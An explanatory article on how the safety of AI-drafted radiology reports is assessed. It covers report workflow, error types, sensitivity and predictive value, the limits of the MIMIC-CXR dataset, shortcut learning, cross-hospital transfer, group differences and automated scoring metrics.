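# Safety of multimodal AI in radiology: what tests on open datasets can and cannot show

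## How radiology reports are written, and what a safety claim about AI drafts must show

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) records what an X-ray or scan shows and what that probably means for the patient. The doctors who treat the patient act on it. Large multimodal models, also called vision-language models, are AI models that take images and text as input and produce text. They can now generate a report from the images within seconds. This text is a draft report until a radiologist has checked and signed it.

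Demand for AI drafts comes largely from a shortage of radiologists. The United Kingdom was 30% short of clinical radiologists in 2023 and is projected to be 40% short in 2028, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures cited by Huang, Islam and colleagues in *Automated radiology report generation*.

Much of the published evidence about AI drafts comes from open datasets, which are collections of images with reports or labels that researchers can obtain, sometimes after registration. One of the largest, MIMIC-CXR, holds chest X-rays from a single hospital in Boston. *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026), a review of 51 studies, lists the narrow range of these datasets among the field's main problems. Whether a good score on them is evidence of safety at a hospital depends on what the hospital needs a report to do and on what can go wrong between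 taking the image and signing the report.

### One chest X-ray, from request to signature

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a report from an open dataset that shows most of the steps. The patient was a man with cirrhosis of the liver from hepatitis C. Fluid had collected between his right lung and the chest wall (a pleural effusion), and a doctor had drained it through a needle. This procedure can let air in around the lung (a pneumothorax), which can make the lung collapse. A pneumothorax is therefore the obvious thing to look for on an X-ray taken afterwards.

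The referring doctor should include that question in the request. The American College of Radiology asks for the relevant signs and symptoms and adds that a specific question can help (*ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised 2025). The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) explains that a clear question and some context let the radiologist offer a few likely explanations instead of a textbook list.

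The images then pass into the hospital's electronic record and on to the reporting software. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals in Illinois. The radiologist opens the images, reads the clinical history and usually dictates the report. If the patient has had an earlier examination, called a prior study, the radiologist compares the two. The man with cirrhosis had an earlier chest X-ray, and without it nobody could have told from the images whether the air around his lung was new.

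The dictated text has two main parts. The Findings section describes what is visible, here a moderate effusion on the right, a moderate right pneumothorax that is "new from prior exam", and no effusion or pneumothorax on the left. The Impression section gives the conclusion, here in two lines with the pneumothorax first. The American College of Radiology says every report should have an Impression unless the report is brief, and that the Impression should give a specific diagnosis where possible and suggest further tests where appropriate. The report should also state anything that prevents the radiologist from answering the clinical question.

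The radiologist proofreads the text and signs it, which makes it the final report and the definitive record of the examination. Sometimes a preliminary report, often by a trainee, has already gone out so that treatment could start. If the final reading differs in a way that matters, the radiologist has to tell the treating doctor as soon as possible. An AI draft should never be sent out early like this, because only the radiologist is supposed to see it. Even so, in its rules for non-physician staff, the College treats a draft visible only to a radiologist as a possible interpretation of the images, depending on what it contains.

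The College also lists pneumothorax as an example of a finding that may be too urgent for the usual channels. The radiologist, or someone acting for them, tells the treating doctor by phone or in person and records the time and the name of whoever took the message. The *ESR guidelines for the communication of urgent and unexpected findings* (2011), from the European Society of Radiology, address the same concern, that routine delivery may not lead to prompt action. If a draft leaves out the pneumothorax and the radiologist relies on it, nobody alerts the treating doctor.

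### How a model writes the draft

The Northwestern model is small by current standards and consists of an image encoder and a text decoder. The software places the current X-rays on the right half of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture and one prior study on the left half. The encoder divides this picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns them into lists of numbers that represent shapes and shades. The decoder, a language model, receives those numbers along with a short text prompt that gives the type of examination, the reason for it, the name and age of the comparison study, and the name of the radiologist who will read the case.

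The decoder then generates the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, usually a very probable one, adds it to the text and repeats until the report ends.

Training sets those probabilities. Kang and colleagues give the standard objective, which they used for three medical models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. It is to make this quantity as small as possible:

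−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input (images and prompt), yₜ is the t-th token of the radiologist's report, and T is the number of tokens in that report. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each next token in the report.

The formula rewards agreement with a text and doesn't refer to the patient. Each token carries the same weight, so "right" in "right pneumothorax" counts for no more than a comma. Much of a report is also predictable from its wording. After "no pleural effusion or", the next word will very often be "pneumothorax" whatever the lungs look like, because radiologists have written the phrase so many times. A draft can therefore read like the work of an experienced radiologist even when the word that matters to the patient depends little on the image. Some researchers add a stage of training that rewards clinical content. *Improving Radiology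 Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) describes work that rewards drafts for covering the right medical terms. This helps with the equal weighting of tokens, but the target is still a written report.

### What can be wrong in a draft

A draft report for the man with cirrhosis might contain an invented finding, such as a pneumonia he does not have. It might miss the pneumothorax, put it on the left, or call it tiny. It might also compare his X-ray with a prior study the model never received. *ReXErr* (2024) lists these five types of error from earlier work on generated reports, together with a sixth, the omission of a real change since the previous study.

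Of these errors, the false comparison has the clearest cause. Ramesh and colleagues found that 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR contain at least one of 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" or "stable". The radiologists who wrote those reports could consult earlier studies. A model trained on the same reports with only the current image learns the phrases without seeing the earlier studies that justified them.

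Kang and colleagues measured the effect with MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on single images, gave it no prior studies, and searched its drafts for 33 terms that imply a comparison. These terms appeared in 22.9% of the Findings sections and 43.8% of the Impressions. When they trained the model with prior studies and other clinical context, but tested it without any, the figures fell to 10.7% and 25.8%. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because some terms, such as "increased", need not refer to an earlier image. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) had already reported the same pattern in a different model, with a share of 43.0%. Deleting the sentences with comparisons from the training reports eliminated nearly all the false comparisons, but lowered a measure of clinical accuracy by 4.0%.

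A clinically significant error is one that could change how the patient is treated. In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) worked with cardiothoracic radiologists to define which errors qualify. Naming the wrong lung is significant, but writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible. Calling a finding "small" is a significant error if it is large, but not if it is tiny. For a lung nodule under 6 mm, a measurement that is off by more than 2 mm is significant. Significance also depends on the patient, since calcium in the aorta is expected at 75 but may call for action at 25.

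Radiologists make these errors too. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), expert raters identified incorrect findings, severity and locations in both AI drafts and radiologists' original reports. This complicates any test that treats the radiologist's report as the truth. It also means a fair standard for a draft is the care patients would get without it.

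### Measuring accuracy

For a single yes-or-no finding, three measures do most of the work. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* (2023), a reference text for clinicians, has the usual definitions:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test picks up: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test correctly leaves alone: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
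- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right: true positives / (true positives + false positives).

The Northwestern team used its model's drafts to look for urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes in a shadow deployment, where the model ran on live cases but its output was hidden from the people giving care. The counts below come from Huang and colleagues, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction.

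| | Urgent, unexpected pneumothorax | No such pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 54 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 97,564 | 97,573 |
| Total | 33 | 97,618 | 97,651 |

Sensitivity is 24/33, or 72.7%, and specificity is 99.9%. The positive predictive value is 24/78, or about 31%. It rises to 71.8% if any pneumothorax counts as a case, because 56 of the 78 flagged X-rays showed one. Both values are correct, so a reader given only one needs to know what counted as a case.

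Because the condition is rare, a system that never flagged anything would have been correct on 99.97% of the X-rays in the table. If specificity had been 99% instead of 99.9%, there would have been roughly 976 false alarms alongside the 24 true ones, for a positive predictive value of 2.4%. Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, so a figure from a test set with many cases will not apply to a ward where the disease is rare.

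All of these measures need an answer key. For drafts, this is usually a reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same images. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) advises researchers to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", since the supposed truth in medicine may be uncertain.

They also discourage the word "validation", which doctors and engineers understand differently, but it remains common. Internal validation tests a model on cases held back from the same pool of data as its training cases. External validation tests it on data from hospitals that supplied no training cases. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes a much-used public dataset in which 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition. A model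 can do well on such data by detecting tubes, and internal validation will not expose this because the held-back cases have tubes too. The draft matters most for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has found yet, and they have no tube for the model to detect.

### Six claims

Safety assurance is a claim that a system is safe for a stated use, together with the evidence and conditions on which the claim rests. A measure of accuracy is one piece of that evidence. Engineers commonly set all this out in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a standard definition, under which the argument must hold "for a given application in a given operating environment". So nobody can assure the safety of a report-writing model in general, only for a specific use, such as drafting adult chest X-ray reports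 that a radiologist checks before signing.

For drafts of this kind, the claim of safety breaks down into six smaller ones:

1. The draft matches the answer key on these test cases.
2. The model gets there by using the image.
3. The result holds at other hospitals.
4. A radiologist working from drafts does at least as well as one without.
5. Patients are not harmed in routine use.
6. All this stays true after the model, the patients or the workflow change.

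Each claim needs its own evidence. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with an answer key and a scoring rule, gives direct evidence about claim 1. For claim 2, researchers can run a text-only control, in which the model gets the question without the image. If the score barely falls, the image was contributing little. If it falls a lot, the model may still have the chest-tube problem, where it relies on the wrong part of the image. Claim 3 needs external validation, preferably at hospitals whose patients and equipment differ from those at the first.

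Claim 4 is about a radiologist and a model working together, so the model's accuracy alone does not settle it. A radiologist may easily correct a poor draft, or may sign a good one without noticing its only mistake. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own reading should have overruled it. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue that clinicians who work out their own answer first gain little from the machine, and those who do not are accepting its advice blindly. They argue that safety assurance must therefore cover the clinician as well as the machine. The usual evidence is a reader study, an experiment in which radiologists read or grade selected past cases outside patient care.

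Claim 5 needs a lot of data from live care. At the rate in the Northwestern table, only about one in three sets of a thousand consecutive X-rays would contain an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax, so a short trial might include no such case to miss.

This list has a precedent in the six-level scheme for judging diagnostic imaging that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. Its levels run from technical performance through accuracy and the doctor's thinking to patient outcomes and effects on society. *Beyond Accuracy* recounts that they held every level to be necessary and none to be sufficient alone. Their levels correspond roughly to claims 1, 4 and 5. The other three claims deal with problems that are more serious for a trained model than for a new scanner: the model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, it can depend on the practices of one hospital, and its maker can replace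 it overnight with an update.

That last possibility falls under claim 6, and so do slower changes. Habli and colleagues point out that an AI system tends to change the clinic where it is used, which can invalidate the assumptions of a safety case that was sound when written. For example, radiologists who checked every line of a draft in the first month may check fewer lines by the twelfth. Evidence for claim 6 must therefore come from continued measurement while the system is in use, with someone responsible for acting on the results.

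## MIMIC-CXR: what a score on one hospital's chest X-rays supports

When researchers report that a model's drafts match the answer key, the key very often consists of reports from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of chest X-rays and their reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A good score on this dataset supports claim 1 for that hospital's patients. Whether it supports anything wider depends on who the patients were, how their reports became an answer key, and how many cases the test contains.

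### What the dataset contains

To build the dataset, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, 2019) searched the hospital's records for patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then collected every chest X-ray those patients had at the hospital in the same years, including those from other departments. This gave them 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients. A study is one examination with its report, usually with a frontal and a side view.

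Radiologists wrote the reports during ordinary care. Before release, the team replaced names and other identifying details with underscores and shifted each patient's dates by a fixed amount, which preserved the order of the examinations. They also deleted a block of clinical information that the hospital's software had copied into the reports, so a model has less information than the radiologist had. They kept poor images, including some where the patient is badly positioned or part of the chest is cut off. About a third of the images come from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too ill to travel to the X-ray room.

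Many experiments need a yes or no for each finding rather than a whole report. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, supplied 14 such labels, including pneumothorax, fracture and "no finding". Two programs, NegBio and CheXpert, produced the labels from each report's Impression section, or from the Findings if there was no Impression. The programs search for mentions of each finding, including abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax, and use the surrounding words to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain.

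The same paper defined the official test split. A radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand, chosen so that every finding appeared often enough. The split consists of all studies from the patients those reports describe, which comes to 3,269 studies from only 293 patients. A finding appears in 89.1% of these studies, compared with 76.5% in the training data. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard for report-writing models, uses 2,347 studies from this split.

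MIMIC-CXR became the standard mainly because it came with reports. The developers of *CXR-LLaVA*, a large multimodal model for chest X-rays, gathered 592,580 training images from public datasets, and MIMIC-CXR was the only one of their training sources with free-text reports. The main open datasets are these:

| Dataset | Source | Images | Text or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 | English reports, 14 labels |
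| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | 14 labels; reports added in 2024 as CheXpert Plus |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 | Labels from Spanish reports |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Maryland | 112,120 | 14 labels, no reports |
| IU X-ray | Indiana University network | 7,470 | About 4,000 English reports |

According to *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025), later teams extended MIMIC-CXR's labels to 26 and then 40 categories, and 61,856 of its patients also appear in a companion database of emergency department records. Researchers also keep using MIMIC-CXR because comparing a new model with older ones requires scores on the same data.

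### What one hospital leaves out

The X-rays stop in 2016, so no patient in the dataset has COVID-19. Every image comes from one hospital's equipment and software. The reports follow that hospital's templates, which Johnson and colleagues say could change over time.

The mix of patients is also particular to this dataset. It includes only people who had an X-ray in the emergency department, and some contribute many studies because they came back repeatedly. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, wrongly call it intensive-care data, though it does include very sick patients. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* gives label counts for both MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford. Of the MIMIC-CXR training images, 33.3% are labelled "no finding",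 compared with 8.85% in CheXpert. Airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, is labelled in 22.4% of the Boston images and 49.4% of the Stanford images. Some of this difference may come from how radiologists at the two hospitals write, since the labels are taken from their reports. Either way, the label rates a model learns from the Boston images would be wrong for Stanford.

The labels are another source of error, because programs assigned them from the text of the reports. Johnson and colleagues checked the programs against 687 hand-labelled reports using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. The score for detecting any mention of a condition was 0.970 for pneumothorax but 0.462 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it). Both programs were poor at recognising uncertainty, scoring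 about 0.5 on reports that left pneumonia open.

That check compared labels with reports, so it could not show where a report was wrong about the patient. It also left out reports that don't mention a given finding. About three-quarters of the training studies have no pneumothorax label, and researchers commonly count these as negative. A pneumothorax that the radiologist overlooked, or recorded in the Findings but not the Impression, is then marked absent in the reference labels.

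Rafferty and Rajan print a report that rules out pneumonia but that the CheXpert program labelled "pneumonia". They also asked two radiologists whether they agreed with 120 labels from MIMIC-CXR. One disagreed with 58 and the other with 49. A classifier that scored 100% against such labels would reproduce many of their mistakes. Scoring a draft against the full report avoids the labelling programs' errors, unless the scoring method itself extracts labels from the two texts, as several do.

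Finally, many findings are rare, so an average score over thousands of studies is very weak evidence of a model's performance on them. In the training data, 1.7% of studies have a positive label for fracture, and 0.9% have one for the group of less common problems of the lung's lining.

### Three calculations

The first calculation shows how strongly positive predictive value depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% for some finding, and that both figures hold everywhere. If π is the share of patients who have the finding, the positive predictive value is:

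sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

If a model flags 90% of patients who have a finding and 10% of those who don't, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common the finding is. When 500 of 1,000 patients have it, the model flags 450 of them and 50 of the others, so 90% of its alarms are correct. When 20 of 1,000 have it, the model flags 18 of them and 98 of the others, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or 15.5%, are correct. A radiologist then has to reject more than five alarms for every correct one. Findings are more common in the official split of MIMIC-CXR than on most wards, so the split is closer to the first case.

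A model could make no serious errors on all 2,347 test studies and still make enough of them in use to injure many patients. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)²³⁴⁷. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/2,347, or 0.13%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases is a shortcut called the rule of three. A rate of 0.13% would mean about 130 serious errors in 100,000 X-rays, which is roughly how many X-rays the Northwestern team covered in its shadow deployment.

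The bound is weaker than that because the cases aren't independent. The 2,347 studies come from at most 293 patients, an average of at least eight studies each. A model that reads one X-ray of a patient correctly will probably do well on the next, which shows much the same chest. If each patient counted as a single case, the rule would give about 1%, so the real bound lies somewhere between the earlier figure and 1%. It also applies only to more patients of the same kind from the same hospital, since the rule accounts for chance in which cases were drawn, not for differences between hospitals.

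The third calculation is about rare findings. Suppose the test set contains 20 cases of a rare finding and the model detects all of them. If its true sensitivity is s, the chance of this result is s²⁰, which falls to 5% when s is about 86%. Taking that as the lower limit, the result is compatible with a model that misses one case in seven. If the model misses one of the 20, the lower limit drops to about 78%. To show a sensitivity of at least 99%, a team would need 299 cases without a miss. If the finding appears in 1% of studies, the team would have to collect about 30,000 studies, more than ten times the number that ReXrank uses from MIMIC-CXR.

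### How classifiers learned to recognise the hospital

All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the next. The classic evidence that they may not predates large multimodal models. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers, which give a probability for each finding and write no text. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana network.

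The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A classifier trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Different pneumonia rates at the two hospitals largely explained this. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about their lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients, the same classifier's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

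Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another classifier separated images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The two used machines from different manufacturers.

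To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When both halves had the same rate of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 for the two hospitals and 0.732 for Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, which made the shortcut stronger, the AUC rose to 0.899 for the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 for Indiana.

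The study also reports real figures comparable to the first calculation above. The team set a classifier trained at Mount Sinai to catch about 95% of pneumonias at each site. Its alarms were correct 48% of the time at Mount Sinai, 1.4% at the NIH and 1.1% in Indiana. Pneumonia was much rarer at the other two sites, and specificity was also lower there.

MIMIC-CXR comes from one hospital, so a model trained on it alone gains nothing from telling hospitals apart. It can still learn to distinguish portable X-ray machines from fixed ones, or the ward from the emergency department, and use that to predict who is ill. As with the chest tubes, this raises the model's score on held-out patients from the same hospital.

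### More recent evidence on transfer

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of image classifier on each of four open datasets and tested them on all four. The best one trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.893 on held-back Boston images, 0.725 on PadChest, 0.510 on CheXpert and 0.475 on ChestX-ray14. The last two scores are no better than guessing. These drops are much larger than in the 2018 study, where classifiers trained at one hospital kept an AUC of about 0.7 or more at the others. Rafferty and Rajan also had to fit different sets of labels into six shared categories and discard some examples from the most frequent ones, so I would not attribute the whole drop to differences between hospitals.

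The result for fixed cut-offs is more useful to a hospital. A classifier reports a finding when its score is above a cut-off, which developers set on their own data. With cut-offs from MIMIC-CXR, one of the seven model types had an average sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 88.3% in Boston. On CheXpert, sensitivity was 91.4%, but specificity fell to 33.5%. Sensitivity stayed high because the model was now reporting findings in most patients, including most of those who didn't have them.

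ReXrank is the broadest comparison of models that write reports. It uses MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray, CheXpert Plus and a private test set, ReXGradient, which has 10,000 studies of 7,004 patients from 67 US medical sites. ReXrank's main score measures how closely a draft resembles the reference report, and higher is better. The table shows the 2024 results for five of the 16 models when they wrote only the Findings section, with each model's rank in brackets.

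| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray | Private set, 67 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 1.10 (1st) | 1.46 (1st) | 1.01 (1st) |
| CheXpertPlus_CheX_MIMIC | 0.81 (2nd) | 1.18 (6th) | 0.83 (8th) |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.69 (9th) | 1.30 (3rd) | 0.96 (2nd) |
| VLCI, trained on MIMIC-CXR | 0.68 (10th) | 0.91 (13th) | 0.72 (13th) |
| VLCI, trained on IU X-ray | 0.60 (13th) | 1.38 (2nd) | 0.90 (3rd) |

Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable. Nearly every model does best on IU X-ray, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is too easy, so a higher score there doesn't show that a model transfers well. Ranks are more informative. MedVersa, whose report-writing training used MIMIC-CXR, ranked first on all three datasets, which is fair evidence that a model can learn from Boston data and do well elsewhere. Below first place, the order changes a lot. A hospital that chose between MAIRA-2 and the CheXpertPlus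 model by their MIMIC-CXR scores would have picked the one that did worse across the 67 sites.

The two VLCI models share a design but were trained on different data. As expected, each did better than the other on its own dataset. On the private set, the model trained on Indiana's few thousand reports clearly outscored the one trained on MIMIC-CXR, which is far larger. Perhaps the Indiana reports are closer in style or content to those of the 67 sites. If style is the reason, the gap may have little to do with how well either model reads an X-ray.

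The private set has its own limits. All its sites are in the United States, and two of the paper's authors founded and hold shares in Gradient Health, the company that supplied the data. According to the paper, the company didn't fund the research or influence its design.

Whether a test set is external depends on what the model was trained on. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UniRG-CXR, a newer model that Microsoft researchers trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, IU X-ray and the public part of ReXGradient. It beat the previous best model on the private ReXGradient set by more than 50%. But UniRG-CXR had trained on 140,000 studies from the same collection, so this was an internal test for it, though it had been external for most earlier models.

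The team also validated the model on external data. They trained a version without IU X-ray and tested it on that dataset, where it scored 2.01 against 1.48 for MedVersa. On 11,815 studies from a private US collection not used in training, UniRG-CXR scored 1.11, compared with 1.23 on MIMIC-CXR, and MedVersa scored 0.89. This is the best evidence so far that a report-writing model can keep its lead at new sites. However, the score measures how closely a model's reports resemble reference reports, and training directly rewarded UniRG-CXR for most of the score's components. The result supports claim 3 only to the extent that the score reflects what matters to patients.

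### Results by patient group

An average can also hide differences between patients at the same hospital. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the two chest X-ray datasets in their study that recorded race. They checked whether the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones equally well in each group and, separately, whether the groups had equal error rates at the same cut-off.

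No model had a statistically significant race difference in AUC, which measures ranking, at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in false alarms, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6. This happens when a model's scores run a little higher in one group than in another. The group with higher scores gets more false alarms and tends to have fewer missed findings.

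Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers should look at the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. Changing a cut-off is simple with a classifier. A draft report has no cut-off to adjust, because it either mentions a pneumothorax or doesn't, and a hospital can't easily make the model slightly more likely to mention one for some patients.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) seems to give a different ranking. It found gaps in a chest X-ray classifier's area under the precision-recall curve of 1.6 percentage points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. But this measure depends on how common a finding is in each group, so two groups can differ on it even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both. The two results may therefore be compatible.

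There is less evidence on generated reports. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared several report-writing models on MIMIC-CXR by race, age and sex, and found that having more training cases did not give a group better scores. Collecting more X-rays from a neglected group may therefore not be enough to close a gap. Liu and colleagues call UniRG-CXR fair because they found no significant differences by sex, age or race, but they tested this on CheXpert Plus, whose test set has 200 studies. White women scored 1.13 and other women 0.92. UniRG-CXR's lead over MedVersa on the private collection was about as large, and it was highly significant with 11,815 studies. The CheXpert Plus groups have so few patients that a real gap of this size could easily go undetected.

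### What open datasets do well

Almost every weakness described here was found because the data were open. Rafferty and Rajan could dispute the MIMIC-CXR labels, and Ramesh and colleagues could count the references to earlier studies, because anyone with an approved account can read the underlying reports. If a company tests its model on its own hospital's records and publishes only the score, outsiders cannot make these checks.

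The terms of access also require researchers who publish results from MIMIC-CXR to release their code, so another team can run the same model on the same cases and check whether it gets the same score. A shared test set makes it possible to compare models, which Johnson and colleagues gave as a main reason for releasing the data. It allowed ReXrank to test 16 models from ten institutions on identical cases. If the models had been tested on different patients, differences in their scores might only have reflected differences in the patients.

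Open datasets are most useful for exposing failures. A few dozen cases can be enough to show that a serious error is common, while showing that it is rare takes thousands. Researchers can find common errors by testing a model on past X-rays, at low cost and without putting patients at risk. If a model often misses pneumothoraxes in held-out cases from the hospital where its training data came from, it needs more work before anyone tries it on a ward, even if its average score is high.

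## Scoring a generated report against a radiologist's report

Researchers who test a model on thousands of X-rays can rarely have radiologists grade every draft, so they use a program that scores each draft against the reference report. Most evidence for claim 1 consists of these scores. Their value as evidence depends on which differences the program can detect and whether the reference report is right.

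### One pneumothorax, four scores

Suppose the reference report is "Small left pneumothorax. No effusion." Draft A is "Small right pneumothorax. No effusion." Draft B is "Left apical air collection in the pleural space, no fluid." Air in the pleural space is a pneumothorax, so draft B is right, although it leaves out the size. Draft A has the wrong side, and a doctor who acted on it might put a drain in the healthy side.

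BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures word overlap. BLEU-2 uses p₁, the share of the draft's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, the share of its pairs of consecutive words that do. The score is √(p₁ × p₂), with a penalty for drafts shorter than the reference. Draft A shares four of its five words and two of its four pairs with the reference, so it scores √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. Draft B shares two of its ten words and no pairs, so it scores 0.

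CheXbert F1 ignores the wording and compares findings. A program called CheXbert reads each report and labels 14 findings, much as the older programs did for MIMIC-CXR. The score is

2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the findings present in both reports, FP those only in the draft, and FN those only in the reference. Draft A and the reference both have a pneumothorax and nothing else, so draft A gets full marks. The labels record neither side nor size. Draft B also gets full marks if the program recognises "air collection in the pleural space" as a pneumothorax, and 0 if it doesn't.

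For RadGraph F1, another program extracts clinical terms and the relations between them. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as the overlap between the two reports' terms and relations. Counted by hand, the reference has four terms (small, left, pneumothorax and an absent effusion) and two relations, which attach "small" and "left" to the pneumothorax. Draft A matches three of the terms and one of the relations. Its F1 values for terms and relations average 0.63, so naming the wrong lung does lower the score. Draft B scores close to 0 because it uses different words for the same things.

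GREEN gives both reports to a language model, which lists the matching findings and the clinically significant errors. The score is

matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Draft A has one match (the absent effusion) and one error (the side), so it scores 0.5. Draft B has two matches and scores 1, provided the model classifies the missing size as minor.

| Score | Draft A (wrong lung) | Draft B (correct) |
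|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.63 | near 0 |
| GREEN | 0.5 | 1 |

Only GREEN ranks the correct draft first. But draft A would get the same 0.5 if it had named the correct lung but invented an effusion, because GREEN counts every significant error equally. CRIMSON, from Baharoon and colleagues, weights errors by severity and ignores normal findings. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the findings in each report and match them. Rules and the model then grade each difference on ten attributes, including side, severity and change since an earlier study. The program stores every step, so a radiologist can trace a lost point to the phrases that caused it.

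The older scores are still widely used. For example, RadCliQ, the main score on the ReXrank leaderboard, combines BLEU (a measure of similar wording), a comparison of CheXbert labels, and RadGraph F1.

### Rewriting the reference report

Two radiologists can agree about an X-ray and still write very different reports. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much these differences affect a model's score. They rewrote the reference reports and kept the models' drafts unchanged.

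With a radiologist's guidance, one research team listed the ways in which reports vary without a change in clinical meaning. For example, radiologists may use headings or prose, list every normal finding or mention only the abnormal ones, and write "cardiomegaly" or "enlarged cardiac silhouette". OpenAI's language model o3 rewrote each reference report in up to 12 such ways, and a second run of o3 rejected rewrites that changed the meaning. The team then used nine metrics to score drafts from nine open models on 13,533 studies from four datasets.

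Thirteen radiologists checked a sample of 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They judged that only six pairs (1.2%) differed in a way that could change treatment, and they rated the rewrite at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of pairs. The changes in score are therefore mostly due to style.

One draft for an Indiana X-ray missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly ruled out problems in the pleura, the lining of the lungs. It scored 0.833 on GREEN against the original reference, which listed the normal pleural findings separately. Against a rewritten reference that summarised those findings in a general phrase, the same draft scored 0 because GREEN's language model no longer found a match.

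Rewriting the references like this also changed the ranking of models. On MIMIC-CXR, scored with RadCliQ against the original references, a model called Libra came first, significantly ahead of CheXOne in third. When the normal findings in the references were condensed, CheXOne rose to first and Libra dropped to second. Across all 12 kinds of rewriting, Libra did significantly worse than CheXOne in six, tied with it in four and did significantly better in two.

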